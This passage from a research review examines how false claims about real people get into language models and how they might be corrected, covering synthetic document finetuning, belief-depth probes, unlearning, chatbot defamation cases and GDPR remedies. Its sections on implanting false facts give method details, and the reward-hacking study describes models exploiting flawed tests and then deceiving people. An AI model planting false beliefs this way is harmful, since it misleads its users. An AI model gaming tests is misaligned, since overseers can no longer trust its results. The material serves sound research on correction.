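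2. The model that is to learn the fact writes questions that depend on it, such as "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?"
3. One copy of the model, the teacher, answers these questions with the story in its prompt. Another copy, the student, learns to give the same answers, usually without the story.

If $c$ is the story, $q$ a question and $r$ a response, the training minimises the difference between the two copies' probabilities:

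$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(r \mid c, q)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(r \mid q)\big).$$

This is zero when the student and teacher give every response the same probability. In this way, a correction that worked in the prompt becomes a change to the weights.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on realistic updates, such as new government officials and company heads, with invented people in the new posts. For Qwen3 32B, answering without written reasoning, the results included these:

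| Method | Rephrased question | Neighbouring facts kept | Question that depends on the new fact | Question that needs two or three new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 85.9% | 4.3% | 15.6% |
| Finetuning on direct questions | 100% | 88.4% | 86.5% | 36.5% |
| Teacher and student, direct questions | 98.2% | 91.7% | 88.7% | 62.5% |
| Teacher and student, dependent questions | 99.4% | 90.4% | 93.8% | 71.9% |

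Even plain finetuning on direct questions made the new fact far more usable than AlphaEdit did. Practice with dependent questions helped most when the model had to combine several new facts. It also helped with question forms that the training had not included, and the model answered 94.1% of these correctly.

A developer could use the same method to teach the model that Lindqvist gave evidence for the prosecution, using practice questions about her criminal record or her suitability as a treasurer. But the updates in this experiment stated that a new person held a post, and none corrected a false claim about someone.

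### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues ask how far an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in ordinary training, and they call this belief depth. It has three parts: whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether the claim survives challenge, and whether the model represents it internally as it represents true statements. They implanted 24 false facts, mostly one at a time and in Llama 3.3 70B, and sorted them by how plausible the model should find them:

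| Class | Example of an implanted falsehood | What the model had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No training text about the event |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with the claim |
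| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge that conflicts with the claim |

The claim about Johnson, who in fact joined LIV Golf that year, is closest to Lindqvist's case because it is about what one real person did on a particular occasion. But Johnson is famous, and the model's training text probably contained many accurate reports of his move.

For each falsehood, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with background, evidence and consequences. They then implanted the falsehood in three ways. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 sets of hidden instructions that were as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective set. For AlphaEdit, which changes weights while trying to protect other facts, they broke the description into single-sentence edits. For synthetic document finetuning, a language model generated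 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, and the researchers trained Llama on these together with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

The researchers tested whether models used an implanted claim by giving them tasks and questions that did not state it. For the claim about baking cakes at 450°F, they asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries, or for a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted and document-trained models usually gave answers that fitted the implanted claim, although egregious claims had less effect on practical tasks. Models trained only on English documents also gave the false answer in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. AlphaEdit did poorly, even with many more rewordings of each edit.

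AlphaEdit's format may explain part of its failure. Each edit links a subject to an object, and a complicated event has to fit that form. The model could not connect short edits into one story, while long edits became attached to the surrounding words as well as to the subject.

To test resistance, the researchers told a model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the implanted claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim. Document-trained models mostly kept their claims, except some of the egregious ones, and sometimes tried to persuade Claude instead.

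Reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens also had almost no effect on Qwen3 32B's belief in six implanted falsehoods, and the model changed its position while reasoning in at most about a tenth of cases. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training may not have taught models to question their own beliefs in this way.

Another model produced these scores by judging whether each answer fitted the false world or the true one. The researchers left out ambiguous answers, so a high score means only that most of the remaining answers fitted the false world. For events after the knowledge cutoff, even the original model often favoured the falsehood, because many of the real events were surprising.

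### Why prompted claims give way

The difference probably arises because a prompt adds a claim without removing anything the model has learned. If the weights already favour the true answer, a challenge can lead the model to disregard the prompt and return to that answer. After document training, the weights favour the new claim. The documents also supply supporting background, and the models in these experiments often cited such details when defending their claims.

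Slocum and colleagues got a similar result when they told a model to pretend that a falsehood was true. The model did well on direct questions but badly when also told to examine its reasoning. This suggests that the document-trained models were doing more than pretending.

However, all of these prompts contained falsehoods, and in most cases the model had learned the truth. In Lindqvist's case, the prompt would contain the truth, and the weights might contain a false claim or hardly anything about her. A correction in the prompt might work better if the model had only been guessing than if it had learned the false claim thoroughly.

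### A stricter test of the model's internals

An ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge, usually classified falsehoods as true and the original facts as false, whether the model got the falsehoods from a prompt or from training on documents. Egregious claims were again the main exception. But such a probe might miss a difference between implanted and genuine knowledge, because it wasn't trained to find one.

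The researchers therefore designed a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects to tell true statements from false ones, then tested it on the remaining subject, so the probe could learn from other implanted falsehoods. The implanted truths helped prevent it from just recognising which claims came from synthetic documents.

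This probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all of the document-trained claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. For the claims it missed, the probe found no single direction in the model's activations that both distinguished them from true claims and worked on the other subjects. The activations could still differ between these claims and true ones in a more complicated way.

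Even where the probe identified a falsehood, the model may not have disbelieved it. Some of the probe's features responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than web text did, so the probe may have detected that difference in style.

The results for events after the cutoff are also less striking, because the model had no earlier account to contradict the new one. The events before the cutoff are more relevant to Lindqvist, because the new claim had to replace something the model had already learned. Three successes out of five suggest that this is possible, but five cases in a small model are too few to estimate how often it would work.

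### Training a model to accept facts in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning requires a separate training run for each claim or set of claims. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026), Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger tried to combine the convenience of a prompt with the depth of document training. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, and before each document they placed a prompt with its fact in a special field. At test time, they put a new fact in that field and checked whether the model treated it as its own knowledge.

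An answer counted only if it followed the fact and neither the answer nor the written reasoning mentioned the prompt as the source. On simple questions about unseen facts from the same generator as the training facts, the original Qwen3 8B met this standard 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. On claims from two public datasets, the rate was lower, about 60% after 4,000 training facts.

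These beliefs held up under pressure less often than ones instilled by documents about a single fact. Sutradhar and Roger had a user dispute each of 80 false facts twice. The trained model still asserted the false fact at the end of 47% of the conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Further training that penalised any mention of the prompt raised the trained model's rate to 55%.

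The rule against mentioning the prompt is stricter than Lindqvist needs. A chatbot could say that it had been given a correction without harming her, as long as it used the correction. A larger model, Qwen3.6 27B, did well by that looser standard. It followed about 90% of the unseen facts, but it both followed the fact and avoided citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases.

Sutradhar and Roger also decoded the models' activations into words and counted how often terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared among the top ten. Just after the original model processed a false fact in the prompt, the average count in the middle layers was 0.534. It was 0.007 for true facts, and in the trained model it was only 0.013 for false ones. The original model seems to have represented the fact as false before it began to answer, which fits the explanation of why models abandon prompted claims. If a model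 had firmly learned that the court convicted Lindqvist, a true correction might produce the same signal.

### A blurred line between real and invented

Training on one false fact at a time also made models more likely, on average, to treat invented things as real. The researchers asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including an invented philosopher called Anselm Thrune and an invented mineral called orrenite. The original model gave the invented things an average probability of 0.008 of being real. The average was 0.343 across 25 models, each trained on documents about a single false fact, and 0.116 for the model trained to accept facts from its prompt.

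The models remained confident that real things were real, and they still recognised most famous fiction, such as Hogwarts, as fiction. They mainly became more likely to accept unfamiliar names as real. Tests on neighbouring facts could miss this kind of spillover. After such training, a model might describe Lindqvist correctly but be more likely to discuss an accountant who does not exist.

True documents might have less of this effect, or none. The models in this experiment learned from confident descriptions of false events, which often included invented people and institutions. A developer correcting a real person's record would have good reason to test made-up names before and after training.

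### Corrections during a conversation

A correction in the prompt can cause spillover too. In *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built prompts from three kinds of example: statements of the new fact, rephrased questions with the new answer, and neighbouring facts that should stay the same. Adding more examples of neighbouring facts protects those facts but can make the correction fail.

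With Llama 3.2 3B, the strongest earlier method that learned which examples to choose got the new answer 87.1% of the time but preserved only 41.0% of neighbouring answers. Wang and colleagues trained a selector on all three aims, which raised these figures to 91.1% and 63.4%, while success on paraphrases fell slightly, from 79.1% to 77.7%. The model still got more than a third of the neighbouring answers wrong, so a prompt which states that Lindqvist was a witness should also name the person the court convicted. Otherwise, the model might start calling that person a witness too.

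A model may also fail to mention a correction when the user has asked for something else, such as improving the style of an email that calls Lindqvist a convicted fraudster. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) reports that models often leave false claims uncorrected when they appear in routine tasks like this. A test that uses only direct questions would miss this failure. The models' measured uncertainty at the false claim was similar whether the claim appeared alone or in a task, which suggests that the models had registered the error either way.

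A corrected answer also does not guarantee corrected reasoning. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, describes cases where a specific correction restored a model's answer but its written reasoning still reflected the old belief. That belief was about what the user had requested, and the test used single samples from one small model, so the results are weak evidence about claims such as Lindqvist's conviction.

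### Beliefs that pass the tests but do not guide later learning

A model can pass tests of belief after document training and still keep its older associations. Jose and Stastny (2026) studied this in *Shallow Beliefs* using reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a test to get a high score without doing the task. Models that learn to do this sometimes begin to behave badly in unrelated situations, for example by deceiving people. A plausible explanation is that the models' training text associates cheating on tests with bad character in general.

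Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model then expressed this view when asked directly, in related tasks and in debates. But when further training taught it to exploit flawed tests, its behaviour elsewhere still became worse, even worse than that of models that had never seen the documents. In the original model, a prompt stating during the later training that reward hacking was acceptable did prevent this effect.

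In a second experiment, about 19,000 documents linked reward hacking to a preference for judging actions by their consequences. The original model had no strong association between the two. This time the documents worked as intended, and after the model learned reward hacking, it appealed to consequences more often when answering moral questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that document training, on the scale they used, can create new associations more reliably than override old ones.

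This is relevant to Lindqvist because a correction has to weaken an existing association between her name and a conviction. The comparison is imperfect because reward hacking is a broad idea that appears often in training text, whereas a model may have seen her name in only a few articles. The experiments also used only one model and one training environment. Still, they are a reason to repeat the tests after any later training, even if the correction passes at first.

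### Whether implanting shows that removal would work

There is good reason to expect document training to remove the false claim. "Lindqvist gave evidence for the prosecution" is another claim for the model to learn, and the method works the same way whether a claim is true or false. The claim about Johnson had to displace something the model had already learned. Slocum and colleagues also found that training worked better when the original model assigned a higher probability to the implanted claim, and it is plausible that an accountant gave evidence in a fraud trial.

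But most of the implanted claims contradicted the original ones. An oven cannot be at both 350°F and 450°F, and a golfer cannot both reject a move and make it. The two claims about Lindqvist are compatible, so a model might learn from the new documents that she gave evidence and still believe that the court convicted her.

Direct tests of whether correction removes a false belief are less encouraging. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), researchers first trained models on false capitals for a set of countries and then on the true ones. After 2,048 correction updates, the models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of factual comparisons. But in a game that depended on the capitals, they chose correctly only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight cards. Models given the same correction training without first learning the false capitals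 scored 88.4% in the game.

The corrected models also did badly on questions whose answers did not depend on which capital they believed, getting 39.1% correct compared with 86.1% for the clean models. This makes it less certain that the false capitals were still guiding the models' choices, because the false training and its correction may have damaged the models' ability to use information about capitals at all. In either case, a tester who asked only for the capitals would have declared the correction a success.

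Researchers have also tried unlearning, which means training a model to forget information. *ShadowBench* (2026) tested this on public figures such as Elon Musk. For the most famous subjects, models often reconstructed the forbidden name in their reasoning and used it to connect other facts. For less famous ones, they connected the facts directly, without reconstructing the name. If this applies to Lindqvist, unlearning could stop a model from naming her but leave a link between her firm's finance director and fraud.

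*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) similarly found that supposedly forgotten facts can reappear when a question takes several steps to answer, and are often easy to recover. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that whether a model appears to have forgotten a fact can depend on the language of the question. Its experiment used invented facts added by finetuning, and real personal information from pretraining may behave differently. Even so, a Swedish accountant would have reason to want tests in both Swedish and English.

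### Too few facts about a private person

A false claim supported by little text may be easier to outweigh, but the developer also has few true facts to use in the new documents. In the experiments, language models could invent support for the implanted claim. For a false claim about patterns in financial markets, the description included named researchers, a brain-imaging study and a hedge fund's results.

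Invented details of this kind would be unacceptable in a correction about a real person. Inventing what Lindqvist said in court, or why she agreed to testify, could replace one false claim with several. If the developer used only verified facts, the documents would be less varied, and the model might apply the correction in fewer situations.

The correction might need fewer than 40,000 documents. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, implanted claims usually began to take hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. For the more plausible claims, repeating a smaller set also worked well when the total amount of training stayed the same. But a few thousand documents would still be a lot of text about a private person's part in one trial.

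Training on so much text can make a model bring up the subject unprompted. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false account of how the drug Relyvrio won approval. The model then mentioned the drug when asked what to consider in choosing a career in health policy. A model trained in the same way on Lindqvist's testimony might bring up the trial when a user asked about accountants. Adding ordinary web text to the training data and teaching the model to associate the documents with a marker at their start each reduced such mentions, but the models still mentioned the implanted subjects somewhat more often than the original model did.

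### Denying a claim without teaching it

A document that denies that the court convicted Lindqvist has to mention her and a conviction together. The closest test of whether this is dangerous is another experiment by Slocum and colleagues. They began every synthetic document with a notice saying that its purpose was to make language models believe something false. In another version, the notice also explained which parts of the document were false.

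The notices weakened belief in egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. When the researchers asked the models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models recognised the warnings, but they had not made enough use of them during training. By the same reasoning, models could keep learning that the court convicted Lindqvist from an online article that still says so, even after the newspaper has added a correction at the top.

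One kind of label did work: an instruction to pretend that a set of false facts was true. The researchers trained a model on conversations that began with this instruction, and when they tested it without the instruction, it did not adopt the falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model had learned them as part of a role. The same instruction worked less well at the top of ordinary documents.

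The authority of a source made little difference. The models learned the claims about equally well whether the documents cited invented people and institutions, well-known ones, or none. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that one court judgment will outweigh several careless articles in training. It mattered more that the documents were consistent and stated the claim directly.

In these experiments, the body of each document presented the falsehood as true and only the notice rejected it, so the results don't show that explicit denials fail. An article that explains throughout that Lindqvist was a witness and was mistakenly reported as convicted would give the model much more to learn from. It might still strengthen the association between her name and fraud, and a vague or hurried question could then bring back the old answer.

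A developer could avoid some of this risk by choosing true statements that rule out the false one without repeating it. If the trial had one defendant, the documents could name that defendant as the only person convicted and describe Lindqvist as a witness against them. If she has no criminal record, the documents could state that too.

An experiment with invented accountants could test whether positive accounts of what a person did correct a model better than denials do. Researchers would first train a model on a few false reports that each accountant had been convicted, then correct some cases with explicit denials and others with positive accounts. They should compare the results with a model that never saw the false reports, as *Misinformation Without Triggers* did for capitals, and include tasks such as ranking candidates for treasurer. Without that comparison, a model that has only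 learned to give the right answer could look the same as one that no longer uses the false claim.

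## What happens when real people ask for a correction

In an experiment, researchers usually know what a model has learned about a claim because they trained it themselves. A person who complains about a chatbot has only its answers and whatever the company discloses. The public record of such complaints contains fairly good information about what the chatbot claimed and what the company offered to do. It contains little about how often the chatbot made the claim, and almost nothing about whether a correction worked.

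### Brian Hood, the whistleblower

Brian Hood's case is the closest to Lindqvist's. In 2005, as chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, he discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials and reported it. By 2023 he was a mayor near Melbourne. Members of the public told him that ChatGPT named him as a guilty party in the scandal, according to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023). *Can a 'bot' be held accountable for defamatory statements?* (Sands, 2023) describes answers in which Hood had pleaded guilty and been sentenced to prison. In The Courier's *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant*, Hood recalled a false claim of 30 months in jail among paragraphs that had the names, dates and places right.

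Several people saw the claim, so a single unlucky sample is a poor explanation. But nobody published how many times they asked, or whether the prison sentence was 30 months every time. A consistent 30-month term would be better evidence of a learned claim than the conviction itself, because "convicted" is an easy guess about anyone whose name appears in reports of a bribery case.

Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a formal notice. He says that the company first ignored it and later pointed to a small disclaimer about accuracy. After he took the story to the press, OpenAI corrected how the newer version of ChatGPT described his role and made the older version return an error when a user asked about his past. *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case* (Panichi, 2024) reported that OpenAI settled and agreed to remove the false content, but Hood told The Courier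 that he dropped the case largely because of its cost.

The error message stopped the older version from repeating the claim, but it also blocked the correct answer, that Hood had exposed the bribery. The newer version's correct answer could have come from better training text, further training about Hood or a hidden instruction, and a user could not tell which. Nobody seems to have tested either version with the reverse question (who went to prison over the bribes?) or with a task such as choosing a company director.

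### Max Schrems and the wrong birthday

In April 2024, the privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint in Austria about a much simpler fact: ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong date of birth for the complainant. noyb called the complainant only a public figure, but its founder, Max Schrems, confirmed in Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) that he was the complainant.

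noyb's announcement does not list the dates, so it is unclear whether the model guessed afresh each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday, or kept giving the same wrong date.

OpenAI refused to correct or erase Schrems's wrong birth date, arguing that it could not correct the data. It could block answers to prompts that contained his name, but noyb reported that this would block all information about him.

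The complaint is still unresolved, as far as the public record shows. According to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian regulator tried to broker an agreement, then decided in September 2024 that it did not have sole authority over the case. The case went to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European office. In the last entry, from January 2025, the Irish Data Protection Commission passed it to a complaint-handling unit, and noyb still listed it as pending at the end of 2025. The timeline in the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* includes four final decisions, none about OpenAI.

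### Arve Hjalmar Holmen and the invented murders

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to a complaint that noyb (2025) filed with the Norwegian regulator, the chatbot replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder a third, and was serving 21 years in prison. It correctly gave his home town, Trondheim, and the number and sex of his children. The age gap between the two boys was also close to a real gap between his sons.

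Trondheim is an easy guess for someone with a Norwegian name. Three sons and a plausible age gap are harder to guess, so the model may have learned a few true details about Holmen and invented the rest. Asking the same question about made-up Norwegian names could have shown whether the model linked the crime to Holmen in particular.

The complaint documents one answer to one question, so it does not show that the model had a stable tendency to call Holmen a murderer. OpenAI replied to him with a standard letter. It later released a model that searches the web, and noyb accepts that this may make the story less likely to recur. However, the original conversation remained available at its link.

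noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and finetune the model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. Finetuning could mean teaching the model to decline questions about him, or teaching it the truth. The second would be an odd remedy for a private man, because it would put more of his family life into a public chatbot. Lindqvist's case is different in this respect, since her part in the trial is already on record.

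This complaint has also moved to Ireland. noyb recorded the Irish commission as the lead authority in June 2025, and Jansen wrote in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) that the commission was still handling it.

### Three cases in court

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI over a claim that looks much more like a prompt-dependent output. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a real lawsuit about firearms, and after several failed attempts ChatGPT produced a fictitious summary that accused Walters of embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Nothing in Tedone's account suggests that ChatGPT would have made the accusation if someone had just asked who Walters was. OpenAI won in May 2025. According to *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 報新聞, the court's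 reasons included that the journalist had not believed the answer and that Walters could show neither negligence nor damage.

The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that a set of accusations about him recurs across Google's products. His suit against the company covers the chatbot Bard, its successor Gemini and the Gemma models, according to 報新聞. He says Google's AI called him a child rapist and a serial abuser with an assault conviction, and linked him to a white supremacist, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, allowed the case to proceed. She has not decided whether the allegations are true or whether Google is liable.

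If each model accused Starbuck of something different, a loose association between his name and scandal would explain the answers better than a shared source would, and there would be no single claim to correct. Because Google publishes Gemma's weights, outside researchers could help settle which explanation is right by examining its activations, as Ferrando and colleagues did with Gemma 2.

Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately built bias against him into its AI, and says he learned this from the chatbot. Adams declined to rule out, at this early stage, that the AI can review its own programming. But without other evidence, a chatbot's account of how Google trained it could be false, like any of its other outputs, and it would be risky to assume that it accurately describes the model's internals.

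The third case concerns an organisation, the German campaign group Campact. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted on X that taxpayers' money funds Campact, which in fact relies on private donations. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction prohibiting xAI from spreading the claim through Grok's account. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that the court treated the post as xAI's own statement and gave no weight to the fact that an AI had written it. xAI had the burden of proving the claim true but made no submission. A single post was enough for the order, so the court did not need to consider how often Grok made the claim.

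This is the one case here in which someone published a check after a legal order. A journalist for heise's *LG Hamburg* asked Grok whether taxes fund Campact, and it correctly answered that they do not. But one correct answer says very little about the rate of false ones. If $n$ independent answers are all correct, the highest false-answer rate $p$ that a standard 95% bound allows is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

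For one answer, $p$ is 95%; for ten, it is about 26%, and for a hundred, about 3%. Even a hundred answers would cover only that wording, a yes-or-no question asking the chatbot directly about the disputed claim. A better test would include "How does Campact pay its staff?" and "Which campaign groups receive public money?"

When the journalist asked about the injunction, Grok confirmed it and said that it adjusts its answers to the law. The order was too recent to be in ordinary training data, so Grok probably got the information from a web search, a hidden instruction or the question itself. The correct answer about Campact's funding could have come from the same source, without any change to the model's weights.

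### Selection by harm

All of these people complained because a chatbot accused them of something serious or because they had the means to pursue an error. So their cases cannot show how common false claims are, or how often they are stable. Suppose a model invents a crime in one of every 10,000 answers about private individuals. If a million people each ask about themselves once, about 100 will read that they committed a crime. Each of them could make an alarming complaint, but hardly any would see the same claim if they asked again.

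The opposite bias is possible too. If a model consistently marks someone down in rankings, that person may never learn of it and so never complain. Nobody outside the companies has examined the internals of the models that produced the answers about Hood, Schrems or Holmen, so the complaints are much better evidence about remedies than about models' beliefs.

### What OpenAI told the regulators

The most detailed account of OpenAI's remedies is in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), also known as PIPEDA Findings 2026-002. The federal commissioner and three provincial regulators investigated the versions of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

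The investigators found that OpenAI had never measured how often these models were right about individuals in general. It had only evaluated false criminal claims about certain people. In the investigators' own tests, ChatGPT wrongly stated that an academic had taken part in a research project, and maintained this when they asked it to confirm. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia regulators found breaches of their accuracy rules. British Columbia's finding covered only outputs that someone used to make a decision about a person, or that one organisation passed to another. Quebec's rule is narrower still, and its regulator made no finding on accuracy.

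OpenAI later supplied figures for newer models. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people that the models answered without web search, accuracy ranged from 15.5% to 70% and averaged 41%. For biographies written by GPT-5-Thinking, OpenAI reported an error rate of 3.7% without web search and 1.0% with it. The biography results are much better, but they cover notable people, and an accountant who appeared in a few trial reports would be harder to describe accurately.

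The company described its procedure for correction requests roughly as follows:

1. Verify that the information relates to the person who is asking.
2. Check whether the model produces it.
3. Assess the case, including whether the person is a public figure.
4. If the information is wrong, possibly finetune the model.
5. If that is not possible, add the person's name or other verified details to a blocklist. Filters then look for these details in users' prompts and in ChatGPT's answers.

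OpenAI can now prompt the model to search the web when a user asks about someone who has requested a correction. It can also block a single detail about a public figure without blocking the rest, which Schrems could not get in 2024.

The regulators accepted that it may be almost impossible to guarantee that a false claim never returns. They found that OpenAI had not given people an adequate way to correct information in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the federal commissioner considered the problem conditionally resolved by the new measures. OpenAI said the search measure deals effectively with inaccurate outputs, but the findings contain no before-and-after test of this and no figure for how many requests fail at the first step. That step could well stop Lindqvist, because she shares her name with a dentist and OpenAI neither corrects nor blocks information it cannot tie to the person asking.

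OpenAI also explained why it cannot remove a person's data from a trained model. Training adjusts billions of weights repeatedly, each adjustment depends on the earlier ones, and there is no record of which document changed which weight. This is a good argument that the company cannot subtract the effect of one news report, but a weaker argument that the model has no stored fact, because a lasting state could hold the claim even if nobody can trace where it came from. Editing methods such as ROME change a model's answers without any such record.

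The Irish Data Protection Commission's one published settlement with OpenAI, *Record of Amicable Resolution* (May 2025), adds little on this question because the commission made no finding about accuracy or correction. Someone in the Netherlands had asked for access to their data. OpenAI replied that its training data has no index by person, and that it had searched for the complainant's verified email address and found nothing. It promised to filter their verified data out of future training. The commission asked the complainant whether this was satisfactory, received no reply, and treated the complaint as withdrawn.

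### Accuracy in European law

Two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, matter most for corrections. Article 5(1)(d) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take every reasonable step to erase or correct without delay any data that is inaccurate, given their purposes for using it. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected and incomplete data completed, for example by adding a supplementary statement.

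The reference to purposes leaves room for dispute. Canadian federal law has a similar clause, and OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it uses personal information to develop models that produce relevant text by predicting likely words. A false sentence can serve that purpose. The regulators looked instead at what people use ChatGPT for, and noted that a wedding speech needs less accuracy than an assessment of a job application. Hofweber and colleagues' distinction between states that serve prediction and states that should be true raises much the same issue. The regulators' approach seems right for a product that answers questions about people, whatever its developer optimised during training.

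Jansen raises the prior question of whether an invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data at all. His answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. By that test, Holmen's supposed conviction would probably qualify, since ChatGPT presented it as biography and attached it to his full name. A story that a user requested as fiction might not.

### Whether the weights contain personal data

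If the law covers only outputs, a company might comply by blocking a false sentence. If it also covers the weights, Lindqvist could ask for a change to the model itself.

Hamburg's data protection authority (not the court in the Campact case) and its Danish counterpart both hold that models contain no personal data. They argue that training turns text into abstract mathematical relationships and probabilities, much as a statistical report contains conclusions drawn from individuals but no individual records. This position rejects the view that a model's belief about a person is a stored fact. It best fits the view that the belief is an output that depends on the prompt, though someone who holds this position could accept that the weights give a model stable dispositions.

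*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* summarises Opinion 28/2024 from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and regulators have to assess for each model how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it with reasonable means. This test is closest to the idea of a disposition, because it depends on what people can get the model to produce. Staufer's WikiMem is one way to measure what a model can be made to produce about a named person.

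*Machine Learners* goes further than the board. It argues that a model's weights can be personal data, just as a JPEG or MP3 file can, even though nobody can read the contents directly. It cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data word for word. This position assumes that a model stores something like a fact, though in a looser sense than a philosopher might want. The paper acknowledges that the evidence for storage comes from correlations between inputs and outputs, which could also show a disposition. In its own editing example, after an edit to the surname of the US president, the model gave the new name in response to the test prompt but the old answer to a related one.

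The Hamburg position is easier to apply to pure inventions, though it looks worse for complainants. If no document ever called Holmen a murderer and the model only guessed, the weights may contain no false record of him to rectify, but the output is still false. The storage view would help Lindqvist more if her supposed conviction came from an inaccurate news report and now affects rankings that never mention it. A law based on the evidence would probably need both a duty to correct outputs, whatever their cause, and a duty to change the model where a lasting state keeps producing the claim.

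### What each remedy changes

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a name | The text that users can send or receive | The weights, and any use of the claim that does not involve the name; true information is lost too |
| Blocking one detail | The text of answers that contain the detail | The weights, and rankings that use the claim without stating it |
| Hidden instruction | The prompt in one product | The weights, and other products built on them |
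| Web search | The prompt, for questions that trigger a search | The weights, and any false pages online |
| Finetuning | The weights of one model | Possibly the claim's consequences, and other models |
| Filtering training data | The weights of future models | The current model |

Name blocking is the bluntest of these. In *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, Binns and Edwards (2024) expect that name-based filters will sometimes fail. They also mention a lawsuit over a chatbot that attributed the acts of a convicted terrorist, Jeffrey Battle, to a technology expert with the same name. Blocking the name would prevent accurate answers about both men, when the system needs to distinguish between them. A block could also harm Lindqvist. If a charity's screening software ran on a system that blocked her name, it might fail to process her application, or it might replace her name with "Candidate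 C" and let the false claim through.

Blocking a single detail protects Lindqvist's reputation better in direct answers, but a filter that removes "convicted of fraud" from a sentence doesn't change her place at the bottom of a list of candidates. OpenAI described this kind of filter only for public figures, whom it generally identifies by a significant online presence, such as a Wikipedia page. Lindqvist is less well known, so she might get the cruder block instead.

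Search can give the model correct information when it answers, and its links let a user check the source, but the result depends on what is online. News coverage made Hood's role clear to anyone who looked, whereas a search for Lindqvist might return the same badly written report that caused the error. The model also has to run the search. OpenAI's measure applies to prompts about the person who complained, and a request to rank five treasurers may not count as one. A hidden instruction is more reliable in that it can apply to every conversation, but a company could hardly list every complainant in every prompt. None of the companies in these cases has described using one for a correction.

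Finetuning is the only remedy in OpenAI's procedure that is meant to change the current model's weights. OpenAI said it may try this but did not report how often it does or how well it works. None of the companies has described using knowledge editing, and it is not clear that it would work better, because edits often change a claim without changing what follows from it.

Filtering keeps later models from learning the claim, but it can also remove accurate information. OpenAI now masks names and other identifying details in its training text. If this removes Lindqvist's name from the accurate reports as well as the false one, a future model will learn nothing about her from any of them. That is a good result only if the model then declines to answer questions about her instead of guessing.

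A change to the weights also lasts only as long as the model. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) notes that OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and did not build its current models on them. Any finetuning that corrected a claim in those models is gone from the product, while a blocklist can be reused with the next model. A company therefore has a practical reason to prefer filters, even when a correction in the weights would help the person more. Someone in Lindqvist's position would need to test each new model with the same questions and tasks, because the new weights may not contain the old error or the old correction.
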